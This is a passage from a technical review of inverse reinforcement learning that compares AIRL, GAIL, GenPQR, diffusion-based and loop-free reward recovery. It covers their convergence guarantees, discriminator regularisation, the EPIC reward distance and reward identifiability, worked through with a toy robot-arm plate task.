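AIRL's reward is uncorrelated with the true one, but GenPQR recovers a useful reward from the policy that AIRL trained. The comparison puts AIRL at a disadvantage because its reward network did not take the action as input, even though the true reward differs between actions, with the anchor action's reward being zero in every state. GenPQR was also given the anchor action's zero reward, which was correct by construction. The low correlation therefore shows what happens when AIRL's assumption that reward doesn't depend on the action fails, and is little evidence about whether adversarial training works. Cloning estimated the policy more accurately than AIRL here and was about five times faster overall.

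Another test varied the number of actions from 5 to 40 with the same amount of data. DeepPQR estimates value from steps that take the anchor action, and its squared error rose above 4 as the number of these steps fell from about 6,400 to 800. GenPQR uses the transitions from all actions, and its error stayed below 0.5. With 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of states and outcomes reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21. These experiments measure the reward directly, but they don't train a new policy on it or change the dynamics.

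### Rewards from diffusion policies

With continuous actions, such as motor torques, a diffusion model can take the classifier's place. As it learns to remove noise from the expert's actions, it learns the *score*, which is the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more probable. Since V doesn't depend on the action, the score equals the slope of the soft Q-function:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a)/α

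If the expert's grip force is normally distributed around 5 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, the score (the slope of the log density) at 7 newtons is −2. Integrating the score over grip force gives Q within one state, up to a constant.

Ji and colleagues fit their energy function to these slopes. They remove its unknown constant in each state by centring, which means subtracting the average negative energy of 16 random actions in that state from the negative energy of an action. The samples for this method, which they call EnergyFlow, all come from the demonstrations.

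Centring makes the signal well defined, but it doesn't separate the immediate reward from the value of later states. In the plate task, centring over the two commands gives 1.10 for command 1 and −1.10 for command 2 in both states, which would again send the plate to the counter after the swap. Centring also gives the expert's preferred command a higher reward in states where the expert is more decisive, whether or not those states are desirable. If the expert chose command 1 99% of the time in some state, its centred reward there would be 2.30 instead of 1.10. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an offset for each state can change the optimal policy in a multi-step task. They attribute their signal's success to its use of state transitions, although their formula contains only the current state and action.

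To test the reward, they trained new SAC policies for 200,000 steps on two simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained on the raw energy plateaued early, while those trained on the centred version performed nearly as well as those trained on a hand-designed dense reward. With the centred version, the success rate reached 95.3% on the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg. Adding a signal for task completion worked best. This is good evidence that the reward can guide learning in the environment where the demonstrations were made.

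The paper's abstract also claims an advantage over adversarial IRL, but the reward test includes no adversarial reward, and the imitation results, which compare policies, include neither GAIL nor AIRL. In those results, EnergyFlow succeeded 93.8% of the time over five tasks, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy and 69.8% for IQ-Learn.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, try to infer the missing constants. Their method runs three stages once each:

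1. Fit Q so that its slope matches the score of a diffusion policy, with a small margin between each expert action and slightly altered versions of it. Then compute V from Q.
2. Fit an offset b(s) for every state, and add it to both Q and V.
3. Fit a reward network to Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

The second stage chooses the offsets that keep the squared rewards small. It also requires Q to be zero in states where the task has ended. The end states add real information, but the preference for small rewards is the same as IQ-Learn's penalty. The plate task never ends, so on that task the second stage would select the same reward as IQ-Learn from the expert's data, with the same mistakes after the swap.

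The samples come from the demonstrations and from a fixed set of trajectories recorded under a reference policy, such as random actions. As in relative entropy IRL, the sampler is fixed, but here it is used to estimate values within each state instead of a sum over whole trajectories.

Chen and colleagues tested the reward more thoroughly than most. They used it to train new SAC policies in three mazes and a simulated kitchen, and the results were the best or close to the best in most settings. For pushing a block and turning a pen, they checked whether the reward could be used to separate good trajectories from bad ones. They also measured its correlation with the true reward on all six tasks. The table gives the average correlations and the training time on the kitchen task.

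| Method | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Hours, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.87 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 18.42 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL (adversarial, with a diffusion discriminator) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 13.72 |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 6.83 |

Avoiding the adversarial game did not by itself produce a better reward or save time. AIRL's reward was about as good as that of maximum-likelihood IRL and better than IQ-Learn's, and AIRL trained faster than both on this task. Loop-free IRL was clearly the best in both reward quality and training time. Its 1.87 hours include training the diffusion policy, but getting a policy for the new reward requires further training, whereas AIRL produces a policy while learning the reward.

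Correlation is also an imperfect measure, because it penalises harmless shaping. In the plate task, the log-probability reward produces exactly the expert's policy, but its correlation with the true reward is zero if one weights the four combinations of state and command equally.

### Values learned from limited data

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that these methods have moved the difficulty to value estimation, and the GenPQR experiments give direct evidence for this. Replacing the neural network in the second stage with boosted decision trees raised the squared error from 0.37 to 1.07 and lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.49. Both versions used the same cloned policy, so the whole loss in accuracy came from the value estimate.

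Loop-free IRL has a similar weakness because it computes V as the logarithm of an average of exp Q over reference actions. If a batch misses the few good actions, this average is far too small, as with a fixed sampler for Z. The average is easier to estimate than Z, which requires sampling whole trajectories, because Q is a network and one can evaluate it at many more actions without moving the arm. But the demonstrations supervise Q only around the expert's actions, so its values at other actions are extrapolations.

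Even near the expert's actions, the supervision is approximate. At high noise levels, a diffusion model learns the slope of a blurred version of the expert's distribution. If the expert's actions and the added noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the blurred distribution has twice the variance and a slope half as steep. Chen and colleagues match a single Q-function to the scores from all noise levels. Ji and colleagues evaluate their energy function at a noise level near zero. Evaluating it at a much higher noise level lowered the success rate on the nut task from 95.3% to 72.6%.

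Adversarial methods also estimate values when they improve the policy, but they can run the policy and collect new data where an estimate is wrong. If the estimated value of tipping the plate is too high, the arm will tip plates, and the discriminator will learn to recognise this. A method that uses only recorded data gets no such correction. The low correlation of offline maximum-likelihood IRL fits this explanation, although the offline version differs from the online one in more than its data. Loop-free IRL did well without new data when it had all the demonstrations, but its results declined when Chen and colleagues cut the demonstrations to a half and then to a quarter.

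## Whether training sampler and reward together is sound and stable

New samples can expose mistakes that a fixed dataset would leave in the reward. But when a method collects them during training, the discriminator fits the reward to samples from a changing policy, while that policy is learning from the changing reward. Unlike guided cost learning, AIRL has no importance weights to correct for a policy that lags behind the reward. Yu and colleagues describe what AIRL recovers only for completed training, which leaves open whether its earlier updates move in the right direction.

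### The gap in AIRL's derivation

Fu and colleagues set out to prove that each discriminator step follows the maximum-entropy likelihood gradient. Their calculation gives the average of ∇f over the demonstrations exactly. In place of the average under the model, it gives a weighted average over a mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, where the weight of each pair is proportional to

p̂(s, a) = (how often the policy visits s) · exp f(s, a)

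The likelihood gradient depends on the model's own visit frequencies p(s, a). Fu and colleagues assume that the policy already maximises its objective, which makes p̂ equal to p.

That assumption isn't quite enough. The best policy for f is exp(Q − V), with Q and V computed from f, and this equals exp f only if f is already a soft advantage. Gleave and Toyer therefore assume that f is the soft advantage of some reward and that the policy is optimal for that reward. They also assume deterministic dynamics and no discounting, though they note that people routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems. Nothing guarantees that f is ever a soft advantage during training, so they offer their theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works and say that it does not demonstrate convergence.

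In the plate task, training the sampler and reward together can make a correct reward worse. Suppose that the policy matches the expert, g equals the true reward (0 on the counter and 2.44 in the rack), and h is still zero. The policy is optimal for this reward and the likelihood gradient is zero, so a maximum-likelihood method would stop. But the discriminator outputs 0.53 and 0.91 for the two commands on the counter and 0.93 and 0.99 for those in the rack, when all four should be ½. Its next update lowers both rewards, the rack's about sixty times as fast as the counter's. If training later converges, h learns the shaping and g returns to the correct difference between the two rewards.

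### What a partly trained policy does to the reward

In practice, the policy takes only a few steps between discriminator updates. Suppose the discriminator reaches its optimum each time. The best f then still contains the log-ratio of the expert's and the policy's visits to the state. That term depends only on the current state, so g absorbs all of it. Under the conditions of AIRL's recovery theorem, apart from a fully trained policy, this gives

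g(s) = r(s) + log(expert's visits to s / policy's visits to s) + constant

The recovered reward is the true reward plus a correction for the policy's current faults. In the plate task, command 1 leads to the rack from either state, so the fraction of time the plate spends in the rack equals the probability of command 1. The true difference in reward between the rack and the counter is 2.44.

| Policy's use of command 1 | Recovered difference |
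|---|---|
| 50% | 4.64 |
| 80% | 3.25 |
| 90%, like the expert | 2.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

The correction helps imitation because it pushes the policy towards states it visits too rarely. But it is an error in the reward for anyone who wants to keep that reward, and it remains if training stops early.

It can also make training swing back and forth. A new policy fully trained on the difference of 4.64 uses command 1 98.5% of the time. That policy visits the rack too often, so retraining the discriminator cuts the difference to 0.46, and a policy fully trained on that uses command 1 only 60% of the time. Each round multiplies the error in the policy's log-odds by −0.9, where 0.9 is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the swings would shrink by only 1% per round.

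Smaller policy steps remove the swings. If each round moves the log-odds a tenth of the way to their new optimum, the error falls steadily by 19% per round. In this example, then, the partial training that invalidates AIRL's derivation also makes the algorithm settle quickly. The exact rates won't carry over to a robot, because real discriminators don't reach their optimum in every round, but the same conflict between a correct gradient and a stable one can occur there.

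### Convergence guarantees and their conditions

Two proofs from 2020 cover GAIL in the following form, where J(π, r) is the expected discounted reward of policy π and ψ is a penalty:

minimise over π, maximise over r: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) − ψ(r)

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, prove convergence to the global optimum for several common ways of updating the policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, a smooth reward with bounded gradients, and an environment where the starting state's influence decays exponentially fast under every policy. The objective must also be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This holds if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the objective includes a squared penalty. If the reward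 is a neural network, the penalty must outweigh the curvature the network adds.

Unlike most implementations, their algorithm also runs an inner loop of reward updates before every policy step. With this loop, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε² for TRPO with regularisation, 1/ε³ for TRPO without it, and 1/ε⁴ for the other methods, so halving the error takes 4, 8 or 16 times as many samples.

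In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) drop the inner loop and alternate single updates of the policy and the reward. Both are two-layer networks whose weights stay within a fixed distance of their random starting values, so a wide enough network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. They prove that the policy's shortfall against the expert, measured under the reward in the class that makes it largest, shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Guan and colleagues add that the method reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on what the networks can represent. Zhang and colleagues write that they place no restrictive conditions on the dynamics, but Guan and colleagues class the result as one for a linear, if infinite-dimensional, type of environment.

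Both theorems concern the policy. Once the policy matches the expert, the two J terms cancel for every reward, and the maximisation selects the reward with the smallest penalty. With a squared penalty on the weights of a linear reward, that reward is zero everywhere. So without an entropy bonus, the conditions that guarantee good imitation also guarantee an uninformative reward. Neither proof covers AIRL, because its discriminator contains the policy's action probabilities, and Gleave and Toyer say that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching a global optimum.

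The maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, whose guarantee does cover the reward's parameters, uses the opposite schedule, updating the policy quickly and the reward slowly. The schedules differ because imitation requires training the policy against the reward that currently best separates it from the expert, whereas the likelihood gradient is correct only when the policy is nearly optimal under the current reward. Gleave and Toyer thought an algorithm derived directly from the causal entropy objective would probably be more stable than AIRL and similar approximations, and the method of Zeng and colleagues fits that description.

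Another kind of guarantee concerns averages over time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) studies a related game, in which a learned simulator trains against a critic. If both sides use no-regret algorithms, which on average do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, their time-averaged strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium. The individual strategies can still cycle, although the paper concludes that this convergence rules out cycling. In the plate calculation, the first two policies have log-odds of 0 and 4.17 for command 1. Their average, 2.09, is close to the expert's 2.20, but neither policy is close on its own. Such a theorem therefore gives no guarantee to an engineer who deploys the latest policy.

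A more cautious approach is to start from a policy that already works. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* pretrains the policy, then refines it adversarially with small, clipped updates against a nearly optimal discriminator. It claims only local convergence to stationary points.

### Discriminators that overfit

The theorems also do not cover scarce demonstrations. Eleven demonstrations of a walking robot, each subsampled to 50 steps, contain 550 state-action pairs. A flexible network can memorise these and assign D near zero to all other pairs. The reward is then almost equally low for a policy that nearly walks and one that falls over, so it provides little signal for improving the policy.

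Most remedies limit the discriminator. A *gradient penalty* discourages outputs that change steeply with the input. *Spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer can stretch its input. *Dropout* randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and *weight decay* pulls the network's weights towards zero. An *information bottleneck* limits how much information about each sample can reach the final layers.

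In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested all of these except the bottleneck. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks and randomly varied more than 50 design choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of regularising the discriminator. For each task, they used eleven demonstrations and kept only every twentieth step.

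Spectral normalisation worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, which the researchers had not seen used in earlier adversarial imitation work, did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest tasks, well-tuned agents performed excellently without any regulariser, but regularisation mattered on the humanoid robot and on tasks with a five-fingered hand. How the observations were scaled often affected performance more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm.

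The finding about the discriminator's learning rate is the most relevant to the moving-target problem. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning acts as a regulariser. Starting from a cloned policy brought little benefit, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly degraded the policy.

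Human demonstrations changed several conclusions. In the two tasks with human data, opening a door and hammering a nail, agents needed more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, and they did better when the discriminator ignored actions. AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers say, but most of the evidence for adversarial methods comes from artificial demonstrators.

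The study also shows these methods in a favourable light, because its main score is roughly the expected score of the best of 13 random configurations, chosen using the true reward, which isn't available in real imitation learning. It measures only policies, so its results can't show which settings produce a better reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, also tuned a range of algorithms automatically in a common setup, and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods.

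### Stable training on the wrong features

A discriminator can also be stable and still give the policy a poor training signal. On *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game in which a player moves a peg to strike a ball, GAIL trained without numerical problems, but the policy played badly. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy was between 55 and 60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% expected if it couldn't distinguish the policy from the expert.

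The discriminator's log-odds fell steadily as the researchers increased the distance between peg and ball. It had learned that experts stay near the ball, which is true but not enough to win. The researchers suspect that it also separated the two players by the size of their actions alone. Its input covered only single moments, so it couldn't judge a sequence of moves. The researchers also froze it at times, depending on its accuracy, which may have helped keep the figures near those of a balanced game. A loss near 0.69 could therefore mean either successful imitation or a discriminator that uses too little information.

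### Reusing old samples

Adversarial methods often train the discriminator on samples from earlier policies without correcting for their age. Suppose the plate policy now matches the expert at 90%, but half of the stored samples date from when it used command 1 only 50% of the time. The plate is then in the rack in 70% of the stored samples and 90% of the expert's. The discriminator still scores the rack too high and the counter too low, which pushes a correct policy past its target. The error fades as newer samples fill the store.

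Despite this bias, Orsini and colleagues found that training the discriminator on the largest possible store of policy samples worked best. One likely reason is that a discriminator trained against many past policies can't specialise in the faults of the latest one, so its reward changes more slowly. For GAIL, this benefit seems to outweigh the bias.

For AIRL, old samples cause an additional error, because its discriminator subtracts the current policy's log-probability while the samples come from an older policy. The best f then contains the extra term

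log π(a | s) − log π_old(a | s)

If the policy's probability of choosing command 1 has risen from 50% to 80%, this adds 0.47 to the reward for command 1 and subtracts 0.92 from the reward for command 2. The learned reward for an action rises merely because the policy has begun to use it more. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, including the log-probability significantly hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored samples. AIRL's shaping term made little difference. They point out that Fu and colleagues introduced both features to recover transferable rewards, which their own study did not test.

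### Newer remedies

More recent work disagrees on whether the discriminator should learn more slowly or faster. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained, so the policy can exploit a noisy reward. It uses several updates per policy step, stored samples and a limit on the size of each reward. Orsini and colleagues found that doubling the discriminator's training helped slightly on the robot-hand tasks, even though very low learning rates worked best without regularisation. Slower learning is meant to stop the discriminator becoming so accurate that it gives the policy no direction, while extra training is meant to stop it rewarding faults it hasn't yet learned to recognise.

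Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, left the discriminator alone and changed the formula that turns its log-odds x into a reward. A language model proposed 200 formulas, and the researchers trained a policy with each on a simplified Space Invaders game. They selected formulas by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which doesn't require the true reward. The winner was

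reward = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

The new formula's reward always lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, where Chirra and colleagues place near-random behaviour, it is 0.002, less than 1% of its value at x = 0. GAIL's reward at x = −2 is 0.13, which is 18% of its value at x = 0, so bad actions still earn a noticeable share. The new formula beat GAIL by 12.5% on the game used for the search. It also had a higher average score than the older formulas on other games and simulated robots, although AIRL's formula had a slightly better median on the robots.

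They also compared it with GAIL under five kinds of regularisation. These are average scores on three games, where 1 is the expert's level.

| Regulariser | GAIL | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL did best here with no regulariser and worst with spectral normalisation, which did best overall in 2021. Chirra and colleagues took the regularisers' settings from the earlier study, which had tuned them for continuous control, so poor settings may explain some of the reversal. The reversal is still good evidence that no regulariser is reliably best across tasks. The evidence that the new formula cures instability is also weaker than the averages suggest. The formula is always positive and these games varied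 in length, so the survival bias may explain part of its advantage over AIRL's formula. It also corresponds to no known divergence and has no convergence guarantee.

### A defence from econometrics

Economists also infer preferences from sequences of choices, a problem that Rawat and Rust compare with IRL in detail. Economists often choose some statistics, called *moments*, and adjust a model until its simulated choices reproduce them. The result depends on which moments the researcher picks. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2023) defend adversarial estimation by arguing that it selects informative moments automatically.

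A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ a nearby guess. The log-odds of the best discriminator between real and simulated data are

log(p_θ* / p_θ) ≈ (θ* − θ) · ∇ log p_θ

Maximum likelihood sets the average of the gradient on the right to zero. A sufficiently flexible discriminator with enough data finds this gradient without being given a list of moments. If an engineer tracked only path length and tilt while the demonstrator cared about grip force, the discriminator could still find the difference in force. *KlaskTron-IL* gives a modest example, in which the discriminator picked out a distance that was also a term in the expert's training reward.

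This supports using a classifier to compare behaviour, but it doesn't justify AIRL's shortcut. In the economic setting, the preferences are parameters of the simulated decision-maker, whose choices must be the ones those preferences imply, so the sampler adapts fully to every trial value of the preferences. In AIRL, the reward is part of the discriminator, and the policy need not adapt fully to each new reward.

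### A comparison that could settle the matter

A direct test would compare three versions of one method with the same reward network, demonstrations and number of environment steps. The first would draw all its samples from a fixed policy, such as a clone of the expert. The second would update the policy a few times after each reward update. The third would train the policy almost to optimality each time, so it would make fewer reward updates. The first version's budget must include the steps needed to train a policy on its finished reward.

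On a problem small enough for exact calculation, researchers could also compare each version's gradient with the true one to separate sampling error from the error caused by a lagging policy. If sampling error dominates, full adaptation should produce the best reward and the fixed version the worst, but slow adaptation should do best if instability dominates. The dish experiment with guided cost learning covered part of this design, but the adaptive sampler's higher score came from the controller trained alongside the cost. Comparing the rewards themselves would require freezing all three rewards and training new policies on each from scratch.

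## Whether the learned reward still works after training

Several research groups have frozen a learned reward and trained a new policy on it. If the new policy behaves like the expert, the reward works for more than the policy it was trained alongside. How much this result shows about the reward depends on the environment in which the new policy trains.

### Tests of a frozen reward

The easiest test of a learned reward keeps the original environment. GAIL's discriminator should fail this test, because its output no longer favours any demonstrated action once imitation has succeeded. But the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities passes perfectly in the plate task, although it contains only the expert's policy. A reward can therefore pass without capturing the expert's goal.

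A harder test changes the dynamics, as Fu and colleagues did with their maze and ant. A stored policy fails this test if the change makes the old behaviour wrong. However, each experiment covers only the changes the researchers thought of.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it can mislead. A good reward looks bad if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can look good. Suppose a user wants a robot arm to put a plate in the rack, or else on the counter, with the floor as the worst option, but the learned reward ranks the floor above the counter. The arm passes the test if the rack has space, because it still puts the plate there, but it drops the plate on the floor when the rack is full.

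*f-IRL* runs the easy test with one expert trajectory per robot and soft actor-critic (SAC) for the new policies. On four simulated robots, policies trained on f-IRL's rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return, and policies trained on a maximum-entropy baseline's rewards earned between 79% and 96%. On half-cheetah, policies trained on AIRL's reward earned −3% of the expert's return. *f-IRL* didn't test AIRL's rewards on the other three robots because AIRL had already failed to imitate the expert there.

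All these rewards depended only on the state, so the half-cheetah results weaken one explanation for the drop that Fu and colleagues saw with state-only rewards on a similar robot. That explanation is that no function of the state can express the effort penalty. If this were the main cause, the other two methods should have suffered too.

### Measuring the distance to the true reward

When researchers know the true reward, as in most benchmarks, they can compare it with the learned one directly. Because a plain correlation penalises harmless shaping, Gleave and colleagues first replace each reward r with a *canonical* version:

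C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount, so the changes cancel. Changes to the potential of s′ cancel in the same way, and the last term cancels any remaining constant. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping therefore have the same canonical version.

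The *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, over transitions drawn from a chosen *coverage distribution*:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) describes it equivalently as half the distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length 1.

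In the plate task, the true reward has a canonical value of +1.10 for any transition that ends in the rack and −1.10 for any that ends on the counter. The log-probability reward has a canonical value of +1.10 for command 1 and −1.10 for command 2, wherever the plate ends up. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. It also includes the reward with the smallest average square, which a weak penalty in IQ-Learn would select.

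| Learned reward | Transitions of the original kitchen | All combinations of state, command and next state | Transitions after the commands swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL's state-only g | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest average square | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

In the original kitchen, command 1 always leads to the rack, so all three rewards have the same canonical values up to scale. A distance computed only on training transitions would not distinguish a stored policy from the true reward. It would distinguish them if the coverage distribution included command 1 leading to the counter, which was impossible during training. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but someone still has to decide which transitions might become plausible later.

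They also prove a bound on *regret*, the return that an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true reward r:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖r‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖r‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio of a transition's frequency under either optimal policy to its frequency under the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics for which K is finite, whereas testing a new policy measures regret in only one environment.

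The bound is loose, though. With uniform coverage in the plate task, K is at most 8 and ‖r‖ is about 1.73, so the bound is about 2,200 times the distance. Starting from the counter, the arm can lose at most 22, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.01. There is also no lower bound on regret, because if the environment moved the plate at random whatever the arm did, even the worst reward would cause no regret.

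In experiments that included a transfer test inspired by one from Fu and colleagues, a low EPIC distance predicted that policies trained on the learned reward would do well. EPIC distance also depended less on the choice of coverage distribution than two alternative measures did.

When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. This seems risky for IRL. In the plate task, the log-probability reward, Ji and colleagues' centred energy and the GenPQR reward with command 2 fixed at zero are at distance 0 from one another. They form a group because all three encode the expert's policy, but with full coverage each is 0.71 from the true reward.

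### What one expert can reveal

Better training can't remove every error, because some rewards fit the expert equally well. Even someone who knew the expert's action probabilities exactly could narrow the reward down only to the set

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · (average of V(s′) over the next state s′)

where V can be any function of the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analysed this set for experts that follow the maximum causal entropy model. It has one free number per state.

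In the plate task, each command leads to the same place from either state, which makes the ambiguity easy to see. Let e be the extra reward for using command 1 itself, and d the extra reward for being in the rack. The expert's preference for command 1, in log-odds, gives one equation:

e + 0.9d = 2.20

The true reward has e = 0 and d = 2.44. The log-probability reward has e = 2.20 and d = 0, and every mixture in between fits as well.

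Now suppose a second expert with the same reward works in a kitchen where the commands are swapped. This expert uses command 2 nine times out of ten, so

e − 0.9d = −2.20

Adding the two equations gives e = 0, and then d = 2.44. The two experts together are enough to determine the value of the rack and to show that the command itself doesn't matter. AIRL learns from one expert, so it has to assume that the command doesn't matter.

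Two experts in the same kitchen can also be enough if they discount the future differently. An expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would use command 1 about 77% of the time, which gives e + 0.5d = 1.22. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves 0.4d = 0.98, and d is again 2.44.

The experts' discount factors must differ substantially, however. With a discount factor of 0.89, the second expert would use command 1 in 89.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the first. An engineer who rounded both figures to 90% would conclude that d = 0 and e = 2.20, which is the log-probability reward again. An error in the difference between the experts' log-odds changes d by that error divided by the difference in discount factors. An error of 0.01 changes d by 0.025 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

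Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* for a set of dynamics if it produces exactly the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. This definition doesn't allow for approximate transfer, so a reward that is slightly wrong fails it just as a useless one does. They leave a version that allows for partial success to future work.

### Random dynamics and the rank condition

AIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on the state makes up for the lack of a second expert when the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable. With random dynamics, it can fail even if all the states are linked. Suppose the rack has three slots. Command a drops the plate into any slot with equal probability, and command b drops it into the left or right slot with equal probability. Now add −1 to the reward for the left slot, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right. This addition averages zero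 under both commands, so no demonstration can reveal it. But it could affect the choice of a better arm that can pick its slot, because it raises the reward for the right slot by two units relative to the left.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) nevertheless argues that AIRL's framework isn't responsible for the poor transfer that several studies have reported. It claims that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on the same rank condition.

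Like the environment that alternates between two states, the three-slot rack satisfies this condition although its reward is ambiguous, so the theorem is false as stated. For the proof, Zhang and colleagues write b for the difference between the learned and the true reward and f for the potential. Averaging over the expert's actions gives

(γP − I)f = b

They then solve the equation with b set to zero and conclude that f must be constant. But they need to show that b is constant, and any potential f satisfies the equation for some b. Also, γP − I always has full rank when the discount factor γ is below 1, so their condition can hold only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

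A standard result about Markov chains is that the rank of P − I equals the number of states minus the number of closed groups of states, which are groups the process never leaves once it enters them. The rank condition therefore holds whenever there is only one such group. This is common, and we can infer little about the reward from it.

The paper's main technical contribution is to analyze this condition for unknown environments. Since nobody can observe P for a complicated robot, Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, with each row drawn uniformly from all possible sets of transition probabilities. In such a matrix every state can lead to every other, so there is a single closed group and the rank condition always holds. They also prove that the remaining singular values of P − I, which measure how far the matrix is from losing further rank, are all close to 1 when there are many states.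 Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this. They extend the result to mazes with a few obstacles, where the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

However, a robot usually moves to a nearby state, rather than to any of 2,500 others with similar probability. For a robot that steps left or right at random around a ring of 900 cells, the smallest nonzero singular value is about 0.00002. Even if the rank condition were the right one, the theorem would not show that realistic movement satisfies it robustly.

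### Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm

Zhang and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning algorithm instead, and this part of their work is more useful. They recommend training AIRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's samples, and then using soft actor-critic (SAC) to train the new policy on the frozen reward. SAC reuses old samples, so it needs fewer new ones. They test both algorithms at both stages, on three transfers between mazes and two from a normal ant to one with disabled or lengthened legs.

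Across five runs of each combination, PPO followed by SAC did clearly better overall than the others and came close to a policy trained on the true reward. When SAC trained the policy alongside AIRL's reward, transfer was poor whichever algorithm came second. Using PPO at both stages gave good results in the first maze transfer but fell behind in the others. Rewards learned in the same way can therefore look good or bad depending on the algorithm that optimises them, which is an example of the error Gleave and colleagues warned about.

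Zhang and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They attribute SAC's problems to the variance of importance weights, but standard SAC doesn't use such weights. A more likely cause is the log-probability term in AIRL's discriminator, which adds error when the samples come from older policies.

The results in *f-IRL* fit this explanation. AIRL failed with SAC, while two other methods, which don't put the policy's log-probability in a discriminator, learned usable rewards with SAC. SAC alone therefore can't be the cause.

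On the ant with disabled legs, the same study reports a score of 141.1 for f-IRL's reward and 145.5 for the maximum-entropy baseline's. Its scores for AIRL (130.3) and the true reward (315.5) are exactly those Fu and colleagues had published. Its figure for GAIL's policy, −29.9, matches their result for the maze, not the ant. The comparison therefore seems to combine new runs with old numbers from a different implementation, so the lead of 11 to 15 points over AIRL means little. All three learned rewards led to less than half the score of the true reward.

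*f-IRL* also learned a reward for exploring a square room and added it as potential shaping to a task whose goal was hard to find. The reward made learning more effective, but potential shaping can't change the optimal policy, so this use would be safe even if the reward were wrong.

### Transferring a policy instead of a reward

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL with *options*, which are sub-policies that each run for several steps, such as reaching for a plate or lowering it. A higher-level policy chooses among them, and each option has its own discriminator and state-only reward. The idea is that a simple reward for each part of a task may carry over better than one complicated reward for the whole.

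The table gives average scores for some of its transfer tasks. The ant had to find its way to a goal in the maze tasks and move a block out of its way in the pushing task.

| Task | AIRL | Two options | Four options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with longer legs | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Ant with one shortened leg | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
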